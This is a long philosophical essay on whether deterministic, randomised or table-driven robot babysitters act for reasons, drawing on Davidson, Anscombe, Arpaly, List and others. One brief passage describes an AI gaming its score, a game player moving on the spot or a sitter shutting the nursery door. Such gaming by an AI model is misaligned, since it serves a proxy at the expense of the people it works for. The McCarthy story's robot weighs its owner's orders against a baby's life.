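# Can Deterministic or Randomised Machines Act for Reasons, and Should That Affect Our Trust in Them?

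## What is the robot babysitter, and what does it test?

To act for a reason is to do something because of a consideration that favours it, as when a man fetches a doctor because his child is ill. Philosophers disagree over whether machines can do this. One common reason for doubt is that a machine seems to have nothing left to decide if its program and inputs allow only one output, while a machine that includes an element of chance seems to leave the decision to luck. Philosophers have debated the same dilemma about human free will for centuries. The question also matters in practice, because someone who thinks that a robot cannot act for reasons may conclude that nobody should leave it in charge of a patient or a child.

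### The case

Suppose two parents go out for the evening and leave a robot to mind their five-year-old. Before leaving, they tell it not to open the medicine cabinet. At nine o'clock the child has a fever of 39.5 degrees, is crying and will not drink, and the parents do not answer their phone. The robot can open the cabinet and give the child something for the fever, call a doctor, or wait.

A reason is any consideration that counts for or against an act, and several bear on this case. The child's pain and the chance that the illness is serious count in favour of helping. The parents' instruction and the danger of a wrong dose count against opening the cabinet. On a broad reading, the instruction also counts, more weakly, against any treatment the parents have not approved, and many fevers pass without treatment anyway. We can assume that, when all these reasons are weighed, calling a doctor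 is much better than doing nothing, which is second best, and that opening the cabinet is ruled out.

The robot can be built in four ways. The determined sitter weighs the reasons and always does what they favour most, so it calls the doctor. The weighted-random sitter weighs the same reasons, turns the weights into odds and picks an act at random, with a 0.9 probability of calling a doctor and 0.1 of doing nothing. On about one such night in ten it leaves the child without help, although it has taken the fever fully into account. The tie-breaking sitter uses chance only when the reasons balance. It would pick at random between two equally good doctors at equal distance, but tonight the reasons favour calling for help, so it calls, like the determined sitter.

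The look-up sitter acts by consulting a table, without weighing any considerations. Its engineers built the table by running the determined sitter through a long list of cases and recording what it did in each. When the look-up sitter registers a fever of 39.5, absent parents and an instruction about the cabinet, it finds the matching row and carries out the act written there. In every case on the list it does what the determined sitter does, so parents watching through a camera could not tell the two apart.

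For comparison, suppose the babysitter is a nineteen-year-old neighbour instead of the robot. She calls the doctor too, and if the parents ask her why, she will tell them how hot the child was. Nobody knows whether the physics of her brain allowed her to do anything else at that moment, and parents don't ask about this when they hire a sitter. The comparison helps identify objections to the robot that would also apply to people. Anyone who rejects the determined sitter only because physical causes settle what it does has to explain what makes the neighbour different. The philosopher Christian List (2025) makes this point in *Can AI systems have free will?*, citing Daniel Dennett's description of a person as made of about a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism. List argues that if mindless parts do not rule out free will in people, they do not by themselves rule it out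 in a machine.

The evening and its sitters are invented for illustration, but a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy, *The Robot and the Baby* (2004), describes a similar case. A household robot, R781, belongs to a woman who neglects her 23-month-old son. The law requires such robots to avoid being taken for persons, and the owner has forbidden R781 to contact child welfare. When it reports that the baby will die without love, she tells it to love him. R781 settles the conflict by arithmetic. It gives the baby's death a value of −0.883 and a human's belief that a robot is a person a value of −0.900. After adjusting for the owner's order, it finds that simulating love beats obeying the rule against posing as a person by 0.002. So it puts on a doll's face and a motherly voice, and the baby drinks his bottle. Investigators in the story later find that R781 would not have rescued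 the baby if a single coefficient had been 0.05 higher.

R781 is close to a determined sitter. The story's computer scientists point out that another baby who produced the same calculations would have caused the same actions.

### Determined, random and merely unpredictable

A system is deterministic if its current state, together with the laws or program it follows and any inputs, allows only one next state. List's example is a chess computer. We can describe it as considering its legal moves and choosing the best, or as a rule that takes each position on the board to exactly one next position. Both descriptions also fit the determined sitter, with the state of the household in place of the position on the board.

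A genuinely random outcome, by contrast, is one that no prior state fixes. The usual examples come from quantum physics, such as when a radioactive atom decays. But only some interpretations of quantum mechanics treat chance as real. On others, the underlying physics is deterministic and only looks random from inside. David Bourget and David Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports a large survey of academic philosophers. Of the roughly 560 who answered its question about these interpretations, 17.1% favoured "collapse" interpretations, which normally treat chance as real. Another 21.9% favoured hidden-variable theories and 19.4% the many-worlds view, both of which are usually deterministic. A robot builder who wants genuine randomness can attach a device that measures quantum noise. This is as good a source of chance as physics offers, though whether its output is genuinely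 random depends on which interpretation is correct.

Most software instead uses pseudo-random numbers, which look random although the computer calculates them by fixed steps from a starting value called the seed. For example, a simple rule might multiply the current number, from 0 to 99, by 21, add 7 and keep the last two digits as the next number. From a seed of 42, the rule produces 89, then 76, 03, 70 and 77. It runs through all hundred numbers before it repeats, and exactly ten of them are below 10. If the weighted-random sitter draws one number on each feverish night, does nothing when the number is below 10 and otherwise calls the doctor, then over a full cycle it does nothing on exactly a tenth of the nights, as its odds require. But an engineer who knows the seed can predict that it will call the doctor on the first and second nights and do nothing on the third. Brian Tomasik makes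 the same point about an imaginary robot named Willy, whose pseudo-random numbers are the same whenever the seed is the same.

This is why an act can be unpredictable to someone and still be determined. Whether they can predict it depends on what they know and how fast they can calculate, while whether it is determined depends on the machine and the world around it. The parents, who have never heard of the seed, can do no better than "nine times in ten", but the engineer can say which night will be the exception. Real generators are far harder to work out from their output than this one, so they are harder to predict but just as deterministic.

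A predictable choice need not be determined or unfree. When List, who dislikes alcohol, goes to a restaurant, he always orders a soft drink. His friends can predict the order, but he thinks the choice is still his because they predict it by knowing his reasons. Parents who have known the neighbour for years could predict her phone call in the same way, without a theory about her brain.

An undetermined choice is one that could have gone another way with the agent's reasons and all prior states unchanged. Peter van Inwagen's thought experiment, which Garnett (2013) discusses, illustrates this. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets it run again, a thousand times. If her choice is undetermined, nothing guarantees the same result each time. We can use the same replay to explain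 what "undetermined" means for a sitter's choice, but what it would show about Alice's control is a separate and much harder question.

| Sitter | Does it weigh the reasons? | What happens if the same night runs again from exactly the same state? |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | Yes | It calls the doctor |
| Weighted-random, with a quantum noise source | Yes, and then it draws a lot | It calls the doctor in about nine reruns out of ten |
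| Weighted-random, with a seed | Yes, and then it computes a number | It repeats whatever it did the first time |
| Tie-breaking | Yes | It calls the doctor, since tonight's reasons do not balance |
| Look-up | No | It calls the doctor |
| Human neighbour | Yes | Nobody knows |

The two weighted-random machines in the table have the same odds, and their records could look alike after a year of feverish nights. Only the one with the noise source makes undetermined choices, and only if the physical process that produces the noise is itself undetermined. We therefore can't tell whether a robot's acts are determined from a product description that calls it "randomised". Whether a machine's choices are determined is also a separate question from whether it weighs reasons, since the determined sitter and the look-up sitter match on the first (last column) but differ on the second (middle column).

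List adds that the answer can depend on how finely one describes the system. A description of the seeded sitter that covers only its beliefs and goals (the child is ill, the child should get well, the parents said no to the cabinet) is compatible with both a phone call and doing nothing. The rerun test uses a complete description, which covers every bit of memory, including the seed, and is compatible with only one act. List thinks the coarser description is the right one for talking about choice, and his argument matters a good deal to whether determinism leaves a machine any alternatives.

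The argument also doesn't usually need strict determinism. A stray particle can flip a bit in the determined sitter's memory, so no physical robot follows its program with absolute certainty. In practice, the argument needs only sufficient determination, which means that the agent's reasons and prior states settle the act, either strictly or with a negligible chance of any other. Mark Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, uses a similar idea and counts a choice as determined for all practical purposes when its probability is at least 0.9999999, which leaves at most one chance in ten million of a different act. The weighted-random sitter's one chance in ten is far too high to meet this standard.

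### Three positions on free will

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Libertarians hold that people have free will and that it requires some of their choices to be undetermined. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will. According to List, they think people control their ordinary choices no more than their reflexes. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 11.4% gave some other answer. The shares add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.

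Those numbers come from 1,785 people, 23% of the 7,685 whom Bourget and Chalmers invited, and nearly all of them work in the English-speaking tradition or publish in English. Compatibilism's strength relative to the other answers had risen by 3.5 points across comparable departments since an earlier survey in 2009. A vote does not settle a philosophical question, and Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that their results are a guide to the truth. The figures still help show who needs to argue for their position. Most of the philosophers who answered reject the general principle that determinism rules out freedom. That principle is behind the objection that the determined sitter "only follows its program", which sounds decisive to many people. The survey question, however, was about free will in general and did not mention robots.

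Compatibilists disagree about whether a free agent needs alternatives. Their stock example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other when his accusers told him to take back his criticism of the Church. Dennett accepted this and still called the act free, because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to abandon his values. The same dispute arises over the determined sitter. It will never leave the child without help as long as its weighing gives the same result, and we can say either that it lacks the option or that it has the option and reliably rejects it.

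A libertarian will deny that the determined sitter is free, but need not say that the weighted-random one is, since freedom may require an undetermined act and also something more. A sceptic will deny that any of the sitters is free, including the neighbour, but sceptics still hire babysitters and presumably prefer some to others.

### Three questions about the sitter

That preference shows that the case raises several questions: whether the machine acts for reasons, whether it is free or open to blame if the child comes to harm, and whether the parents may trust it with the child. People often treat an answer to one as settling the next ("it is only a program, so it isn't really choosing, so I wouldn't leave it with a baby"), but each step needs its own argument.

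Whether the machine acts for reasons depends on what leads it to call the doctor. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Constantine Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which someone acts. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but they did not stay away for that reason. Similarly, a row in a table is the reason why the look-up sitter called the doctor, but it is much less clear that the child's fever was a reason for which it called. The determined sitter has a stronger claim to have acted for that reason.

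Freedom and blame involve further conditions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly asks separately in her book on free will, *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, whether determinism would rule out moral responsibility, responsiveness to reasons and a meaningful life. She answers no each time, but grants that people in a deterministic world would lack a kind of freedom that some of them want, the power to choose their own deepest concerns. List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility. He takes free will to be a capacity for choice and control, which great apes plausibly have. Moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, which animals largely lack. A robot babysitter could in principle have free will without moral cognition, in which case it would make no sense to blame it for looking after a child badly.

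Someone can act for reasons, and do so freely, without being trustworthy. A three-year-old acts for reasons, but no parent would leave her in charge of a baby. A cruel adult may act for reasons, freely, and deserve blame for what he does, but parents should not hire him either. Yet families rely every night on smoke alarms, which have no reasons at all. The alarm shows that parents can sensibly rely on something without first deciding whether it is free. It does not show that they can trust a robot, because relying on a device may be different from trusting a carer, who is supposed to respond to the fact that someone depends on her.

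The committee that investigates R781 in McCarthy's story makes much the same separation in public. A professor of humanities suggests that the robot may really have loved the baby. The computer scientists reply that they could have programmed it to love but had not, and the chairman accepts their view. Of the millions of people who send in opinions, 11 million want to give the robot a medal and 3 million want the police to shoot it. The manufacturer warns the committee that once R781 calculates that the boy would survive without it, if only barely, the rule against posing as a person will outweigh everything else and the robot will stop looking after him. The committee votes ten to five to leave the baby in its care, and because of the warning, the majority have the robot explicitly told to continue.

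## What is it to act for a reason, and can a machine do it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an act in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and which guide what she does. The two usually coincide, but if the thermometer is broken and the child is well, the neighbour has a motivating reason to call the doctor and no normative one. Whether a robot can act for a reason is a question about motivating reasons, so a robot sitter with a faulty sensor might act for a reason even when it calls a doctor unnecessarily.

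### Davidson: reasons as causes

Most work on the question starts from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason for acting has two parts. One is a pro attitude, meaning any favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind, such as a desire, a moral principle or a passing whim. The other is the belief that the act is of that kind. The neighbour wants to do whatever will help the child, and she believes that calling a doctor will help. Davidson calls such a pair the primary reason for the act and claims it causes the act.

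Davidson's main argument is that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the neighbour is in love with the doctor on call. She knows the child is ill and wants to help, but she would have found an excuse to ring that night anyway. Both reasons make the call sensible from her point of view, but only one is why she rang. He thinks an account of reasons has to explain why she acted on one reason and not the other, and that causation explains it.

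Davidson was arguing against philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we explain an act by fitting it into a pattern rather than by citing its causes. In one of their examples, a driver raises his arm, and we understand the movement when we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agrees that the new description helps. But we often redescribe an event by naming its cause, as when we call an injury a burn, so a redescription can also be a causal explanation. And a driver who knows that he ought to signal might raise his arm at the junction to wave to a friend. His movement would fit the pattern, but we would give the wrong reason if we explained it as a signal. Later defenders of the causal view add that people mostly do what their reasons favour, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons had no influence on them.

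On Davidson's account, acting for a reason does not require deliberation. A cook who adds sage to a stew acts for a reason if he wants it to taste better and believes that sage will do it. He need not spell this out, because he could have reasoned from those attitudes to the act. Nor does the belief have to be true. If a man boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario, his belief still explains why he got on. Davidson also does not require a special act of will between the attitudes and the movement.

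Davidson's account does not require the causes of an action to leave the outcome open, so being determined does not stop the sitter from acting for a reason. The sitter has one internal state that inclines it towards acts that help the child and another that represents calling a doctor as such an act, and together they cause the call. If these states count as a pro attitude and a belief, the sitter acts for a reason in Davidson's sense. Whether they count is far from settled, and depends partly on whether such states can come from a designer and whether they need to be conscious.

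### The right cause working in the wrong way

Davidson later pointed out a gap in his own account, which philosophers call the problem of deviant causation. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the act they favour, but he did not do it for that reason, or even intentionally. Brewer, discussing the same example, concludes that an act can depend causally on a belief and a desire that make it reasonable without the agent having acted for that reason.

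The same thing could happen to the neighbour. She wants to reach a doctor and believes that the emergency key on her phone will do it. Thinking about how ill the child may be makes her hands shake so badly that she drops the phone, and it lands on the key. Her desire and belief gave her a reason to make the call, and they also caused it, but only by accident.

The same sort of accident could happen to the robot. Suppose the determined sitter works out that it should call a doctor, but the calculation overloads its processor. The machine restarts and redials the last number in its memory, which happens to be the doctor's. The log would record that the fever led to the calculation and the calculation led to the call. But if the last number had been a pizzeria's, the sitter would have called the pizzeria, even though it had reached the same conclusion about the child.

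An obvious repair is to specify how the reason must cause the act. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the chain of causes must roughly follow the steps of the agent's practical reasoning. That helps with a case of Daniel Bennett's, in which a man shoots at his victim, misses and stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The killer planned to kill with the bullet, so the chain of causes didn't follow his reasoning. Armstrong's proposal doesn't help with the climber, where the chain goes wrong inside him, between the attitudes and the movement. We could add that his desire and belief must first make him want to loosen his grip, but this new want might unnerve him too.

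Davidson despaired of spelling out how reasons must cause an action for it to be done for those reasons, and he called the account that remained "incomplete and unsatisfactory". Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this defeatism and thinks it contains an insight.

In practice, the gap may cause less trouble with robots than with people, because engineers can read the log and see that the restart was not part of the weighing. They can tell because they know which process they meant to run. That knowledge lets them recognise a malfunction in this machine, but it doesn't provide a general definition of acting for a reason.

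### Anscombe: reasons are not causes

In *Intention* (1957), one of the books Davidson was answering, Elizabeth Anscombe denied that a motive is any kind of cause. She held that an act is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason. *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching text from God and the Good Life, gives two of her examples. A man who knocked a cup off a table explains that he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. A man who killed someone explains that his victim had killed his father. Both answers mention an earlier event, so we can't tell reasons from causes by their timing. But the avenger sees the earlier event as a harm and his own act as repaying it, while the startled man sees nothing in the face that counts in favour of knocking over a cup.

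Keshav Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* reconstructs Anscombe's positive view, on which the question "Why?" does not apply if the agent did not know she was doing the thing, if the movement was involuntary, or if her answer gives only a cause or some evidence that she would do it. When the question does apply, the reason is part of the act's structure rather than a separate cause of it. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each step is his reason for the one before it. Similarly, the sitter presses the keys to dial, dials to reach a doctor, and reaches a doctor to get the child treated. If the call also ties up the line just as the parents ring back, and the sitter does not know this, then it does not tie up the line for a reason.

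Anscombe thought that deviant causation was fatal to Davidson's theory. She argued that whatever causal connection he found, we could still ask whether the agent had acted for the sake of the end. On her view, the reason is not a separate thing that has to connect with the act in the right way, so this problem does not arise. But Singh notes that at least one critic has described a parallel problem for accounts like hers.

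Her view is stricter than Davidson's in another respect. She holds that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. A sitter that had to read its own log to find out why it had called would not meet this standard. But neither would a person who discovers her motive only years later, say in therapy, and Anscombe accepted that such a person could not have acted from that motive. Most philosophers now reject this view, as Singh says, partly because psychological studies seem to show people misreporting what moved them. Using the standard to exclude the robot would also exclude a good deal of human behaviour.

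Anscombe also granted that the line between a reason and a mental cause is not always sharp. Her example is putting something down because someone told you to, which is roughly the position of a machine following instructions.

### Arpaly's three kinds of causation

Whether or not reasons are causes, the fever can lead to the call in very different ways. Arpaly (2006) sorts these into three kinds in *Reason Responsiveness in a Deterministic World*, a chapter of her book on free will. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls them "robot causation", "content-efficacious causation" and "reasons responsiveness".

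In robot causation, only physical properties matter. Another review of the book, in Metapsychology, reports Arpaly's example of an opera singer whose note breaks a glass. The meaning of the words is irrelevant, since any sound with the same pitch and volume would have broken the glass. Similarly, a cheap baby monitor might ring for help whenever the noise in the nursery passes 90 decibels, whether it comes from a crying child or a lorry in the street.

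In causation by content, the effect depends on what something is about. When the same singer performs a love song, a recently divorced listener bursts into tears, though a song about the weather would not have made him cry. The love song's content causes his tears but gives him no reason to cry, because it does not count in favour of crying in the way that a fever counts in favour of calling a doctor. The neighbour's shaking hands and the climber's loosening grip are also examples. Each is caused by the content of a thought, but neither is a response to what the thought favours.

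An agent responds to a reason only if the content moves her because it favours what she does. If the love song makes the listener see that he owes his former wife an apology, and he phones her to apologise, he has responded to a reason. So has the neighbour who calls the doctor because the child needs one.

Arpaly's opponent thinks that determinism reduces the third kind to the first. If prior causes settle everything, he argues, then a person who "responds" to a reason is no different from a glass responding to a note, or from a robot moving as its programmer's inputs dictate. Arpaly replies that this would mean giving up the standard materialist accounts of the mind, on which the content of a thought helps to cause what the thinker does. Determinism does not imply that the only properties that can have effects are the ones that affect a glass. Even if the broken glass, the tears and the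 apology were all determined, we would still need to mention the song's meaning to explain the tears and the apology, and to explain the apology we would also need to mention the reason the song gave the listener to apologise.

This reply will not persuade someone who already rejects those accounts of the mind. It also concerns what determinism rules out, so it doesn't show that any particular machine responds to reasons. But the name "robot causation" is no evidence that robots are limited to the first kind. The noise-triggered monitor is limited to it, but whether the determined sitter is too depends on how it works inside. Arpaly thinks that human behaviour itself closely mixes all three kinds. In one evening, the neighbour might jump at a scream, tremble at the thought of meningitis and call the doctor for a good reason.

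Arpaly disagrees with Anscombe about self-knowledge. According to the Notre Dame review, she thinks a person can respond to moral reasons, and deserve praise for it, without being aware of doing so. A standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim while believing he ought to turn him in. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* suggests that Huck experiences the reasons as pointing him towards helping, much as a young jazz pianist hears one chord lead to the next. If responding to reasons always requires such an experience, only a conscious machine could do it.

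### Reasons-responsiveness and the actual mechanism

If the fever really is the sitter's reason, the sitter should behave differently when the reasons change. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility around this idea. They require moderate reasons-responsiveness, which means that the process leading to the act must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider and be able to act on at least some of them.

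The first requirement excludes a sitter that treats a temperature of 39.5 as a reason to call a doctor but not a temperature of 40.5, when nothing else has changed. The second is deliberately weaker. Someone may see that she should put her phone away and watch the child, but not do it. We still hold her responsible, because the capacity that failed tonight works on other occasions.

Fischer and Ravizza apply the test to the process that actually produced the act rather than to the agent as a whole. Their reason comes from a type of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous. Suppose the manufacturer has fitted the determined sitter with a backup circuit. If the sitter's weighing ever comes out against calling a doctor, the circuit will force it to call. Tonight the weighing favours the call, so the circuit does nothing. The robot as a whole would have called whatever its weighing had concluded,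 so it looks completely unresponsive to reasons. But the circuit had no part in tonight's call. To find out whether the weighing responds to reasons, we have to ignore the idle circuit and see what the weighing would do if the child were well.

Davidson discusses the same kind of case and makes a related point. A person might have done the same thing anyway, because outside forces would have made him, but then he would not have done it intentionally. So something still depended on him, namely whether he did it intentionally. (Whether responsibility also requires an ability to do otherwise is a separate dispute.)

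### Changing one fact at a time

The determined sitter and the look-up sitter are the two robots that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose the determined sitter weighs reasons by adding up points. The fever adds 5 to calling a doctor, the child's refusal to drink adds 3, and the parents' reluctance to allow treatment they have not approved takes away 2. Waiting scores 2, because many fevers pass by themselves. On the evening as first described, calling wins by 6 to 2. We can change one fact at a time.

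| What changes | Determined sitter | Look-up sitter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Calls the doctor (6 to 2) | Calls the doctor |
| The child is drinking normally | Calls the doctor (3 to 2) | Calls the doctor |
| The child has no fever | Waits (1 to 2) | Waits |
| The phone line is dead, which is not in the table | Carries the child to a nurse across the hall | Dials, and does nothing more |

The two robots match in the first three rows because the engineers put those cases in the look-up sitter's table. For any case in that table, the look-up sitter responds to changes in the facts as precisely as the determined sitter does, so it would pass a test that used only those cases.

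The sitters differ in the last row, where the line is dead. The determined sitter still favours whatever will help the child, but it no longer believes that dialling will help, so it looks for something else. Davidson's two-part account of reasons predicts this, since the same attitude with a different belief should produce a different act. The look-up sitter has no entry for a dead line, so it follows the entry for a feverish child and dials. The determined sitter could also fail by dialling if its builders left out a way to represent a dead line or to think of the nurse.

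The gap between the two grows quickly as more facts matter. With 30 facts, each of which may be present or absent, there are more than a billion possible evenings. A sitter that adds points can cover them all with 30 weights for each act, while a table needs a row for every evening. A million rows would cover less than 0.1 per cent of the evenings.

Suppose the engineers had unlimited time and memory and filled in every row. We could then tell the two robots apart only by changing something inside them, not by changing the evening. If we raise the determined sitter's points for refusing to drink from 3 to 5, it behaves differently on every evening when two extra points are enough to change its decision, whereas changing one entry in the table changes the look-up sitter's behaviour on only one evening. No part of the look-up sitter represents the general fact that a child who will not drink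 needs help. A pro attitude in Davidson's sense is general in this way, because it favours acts of a certain kind. So even the complete table seems to lack what his account requires, although it would pass any test of behaviour.

Fischer and Ravizza's focus on the actual process supports the same conclusion. A process that weighed reasons helped produce the table, but it ran months ago in a laboratory, on another machine. Tonight the robot calls because it matches a row in the table. Someone could reply that the relevant process includes the laboratory work, and there is no agreed rule for where a process begins. But if we include that work, the determined sitter and its engineers deserve at least as much credit for responding to reasons as the robot in the nursery does.

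Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's doesn't, the mistake is in what he bought. The engineers compiled their table as the detective compiled his list, by recording another agent's acts, but the look-up sitter uses it as the shopper uses his, to guide what it does. Unlike the shopper, who wants the things on his list, the look-up sitter has no wants that its table serves.

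Real machines can fall between these extremes. A look-up sitter that searched for the most similar row when it found no exact match would handle new cases better. If its measure of similarity reflected what matters to a sick child, it would have started to weigh. Experiments are needed to find out where current AI models fall between the table and the weigher.

### Kokko: responding to reasons by degrees

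A scale suits these intermediate cases better than a single threshold. Ville Kokko proposes one in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper in the proceedings of AISB, a society for AI research. He sets aside Fischer and Ravizza's definitions, partly because they are all-or-nothing. For Kokko, an agent is more responsive the more it reacts appropriately to the right reasons, which are those that take all its interests into account together. An addict's craving overrides his other interests, so acting on it makes him less responsive. A firm moral conviction may also override other wishes, but it does so because the agent judges that acting on it is best overall.

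Kokko modifies one part of List's theory of free will. He worries that if free choices must be undetermined, an agent might clearly see that one option is better and still take the worse one. So he gives the agent a set of open options and a deterministic "choice function", which always picks the best option if there is a single best one. The determined sitter almost fits this description. Kokko adds that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought of God as an ideal agent who always acts on the best reasons and is no less free as a result.

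An AI that plays a computer game may discover that it can raise its score by moving back and forth on the spot, and never try to finish the game. Kokko calls such a system a partial agent, because it has one goal and cannot weigh anything against it. He contrasts it with a person whose task is to reach a flag in a field. She walks round a wall if it is in her way, but abandons the task if she finds someone badly injured. A babysitting robot that earned points only for minutes without crying would be like the game-playing AI, since it could raise its score by shutting the nursery door.

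His contrast between one goal and many is best understood as a difference in which considerations can affect the result. The determined sitter, like the game player, compares single numbers and picks the highest. But the child's fever, the refusal to drink and the parents' wishes all feed into the sitter's total, while the game player's score left out what its designers cared about.

Kokko conjectures that a machine able to pursue goals intelligently in all sorts of circumstances would already need to weigh different goals flexibly, and so would no longer mindlessly pursue a score. He offers no experiments to support this. He calls his observations very preliminary and accepts that such a machine might still act against people on purpose.

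### Are the machine's reasons only borrowed?

A critic might grant all this and still object that the determined sitter deals only with numbers that stand for reasons, not with the reasons themselves, and that other people chose those numbers.

The objection conflates two complaints. The first is that the sitter handles only representations, which is true of everybody. The neighbour can learn about the child's illness only through what she sees, feels and reads off a thermometer, and if these mislead her she will act on the mistake, like the man on the plane to Ontario.

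The second complaint is that other people supplied the machine's reasons. But the neighbour also learned from other people, perhaps her parents or a first-aid instructor, that a high fever is dangerous. She didn't choose to care about children either, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arpaly thinks the idea of choosing one's own deepest concerns is ultimately incoherent. If reasons had to be self-made, nobody would act for reasons. The neighbour can even act for a reason while following someone else's instructions, for example if the child's parents leave a card that reads "over 39, call the doctor" and she follows it because she trusts them and wants the child to be safe.

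A remark by Kokko strengthens the objection. When designers train an AI on a score that only roughly captures what they want, he says, the system that responds to the real reasons is "the combination of us and the AI". The machine pursues the score, and the people notice when doing so no longer serves their goal. The same could be true of a robot sitter. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 39.5 while the child is cool to the touch and playing. A sitter that weighs only the thermometer reading will keep calling the doctor, evening after evening, until an engineer investigates. In that case the engineer is the one who responds to the child's health, and the critic is right about the robot.

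A better sitter would notice that the thermometer reading didn't fit the bricks, feel the child's forehead and disregard the reading. Its designers would still have supplied all its concerns, but it would be responding to the child's condition and not merely to the number they chose to represent it. It might still be unable to ask whether 5 points was the right weight for a fever. The neighbour can question some of her own priorities in this way, though hardly all of them at once.

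## Does determinism stop a machine from weighing reasons?

An engineer could explain the deterministic robot sitter's phone call without mentioning the child. A sensor produced a voltage, the voltage set bits in the robot's memory, the processor ran several million operations on them, and a circuit dialled a number. Each state led to the next by fixed steps, so reasons seem to play no role.

### A complete mechanical explanation

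Norman Malcolm raised this worry about people in "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968; reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). He imagined a complete science of the nervous system that gives sufficient causes for every bodily movement not produced by outside forces. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat on to a roof and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. We would normally explain his climb by his wants and beliefs. But Malcolm argued that if the man's neural states are enough to produce his every movement, he would have climbed the ladder in the same way without intending to fetch the hat, so his intention would explain nothing.

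Malcolm did not think that such a science could refute our everyday principles about intention, because they follow from what "intend" means. For example, someone who intends to get his hat back, and thinks he needs the ladder, will climb it if nothing interferes. But a complete science could show that these principles never apply to anyone, because intentions that never affected behaviour would not be intentions at all. This led Malcolm to a paradox, since asserting something is an intentional act, and so nobody could consistently assert that the science was true. He accepted that the paradox doesn't make the science false, and in a postscript he admitted that he had not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other.

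Malcolm's objection applies to any mechanism, deterministic or not, as Daniel Dennett points out in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973). A mechanical explanation with random gaps seems to displace reasons just as much as one without them. So anyone who rejects the determined sitter on Malcolm's grounds must also reject the weighted-random sitter, because its noise source is just another part of the mechanism.

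Dennett thinks we wrongly take mechanical explanations to rule out reasons, because we mostly look for such explanations when something has broken down. If a man never says the word "father", a psychoanalyst might suspect unconscious hatred and a neighbour might suspect a bet. If a surgeon then finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain, we drop both theories. But if a scientist handed us twenty volumes on how the man's whole brain controls his behaviour, we would have no similar ground for saying that he never acts for a reason. Dennett draws a comparison with a desk calculator multiplying 18 by 6, whose circuits make it answer 108, which is still the right answer.

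Alasdair MacIntyre argued that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration could change it, and that it therefore can't be the effect of sufficient causes. Dennett replies that giving someone a consideration is itself a cause, because the sound waves move the listener's eardrums and change their brain. If a visitor tells the determined sitter that the child has just had a long drink, the bits in its memory change, and its totals may change too. Dennett distinguishes inputs that have their effect through the information they carry from inputs that bypass it. If you creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but not because you asked him to.

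Dennett concedes that no finite machine can be certain to respond sensibly to everything, though he thinks the same is true of human beings. His example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches meanwhile, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. Engineers could correct a robot wasp's failures one by one, but in his view they could never guarantee that none remained. So being a mechanism rules out perfect rationality, but we don't expect that of the people we trust.

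Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only a biological explanation. But when someone holds her breath to stop hiccups, she is acting, because we can explain her behaviour by her reasons as well as her nerves. Hooker imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and tells its owner that a mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to keep away from water. Even if the owner knows the program well enough to have predicted all this, the robot is still an agent on Hooker's view, as long as she can regularly and reasonably explain what it does by reasons it can give.

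This makes the second explanation rather easy to get. The sitter that crashed and redialled the last number in its memory could also say it called because of the child's fever, which would be coherent but false. We need some way to check that the stated reason led to the action.

### Which state made the difference?

List uses a test that he developed with Peter Menzies. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an act if two statements about what would have happened are true:

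1. Without that mental state, the agent would not have performed the act.
2. With that mental state, in other similar circumstances, the agent would still have performed it.

The determined sitter's conclusion that calling the doctor is best passes the test. If the sitter had not reached that conclusion, it would not have called. When the child has no fever, for example, waiting wins by 2 points to 1 and the sitter waits. If it had reached the same conclusion with the curtains open, or with the child in another bed, it would still have called.

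The robot's exact electronic state, down to the last bit, fails the first condition. If the thermometer had read 39.51 instead of 39.50, the robot would have been in a different state but would still have called the doctor. The exact state was enough to produce the call, but it includes many details that made no difference.

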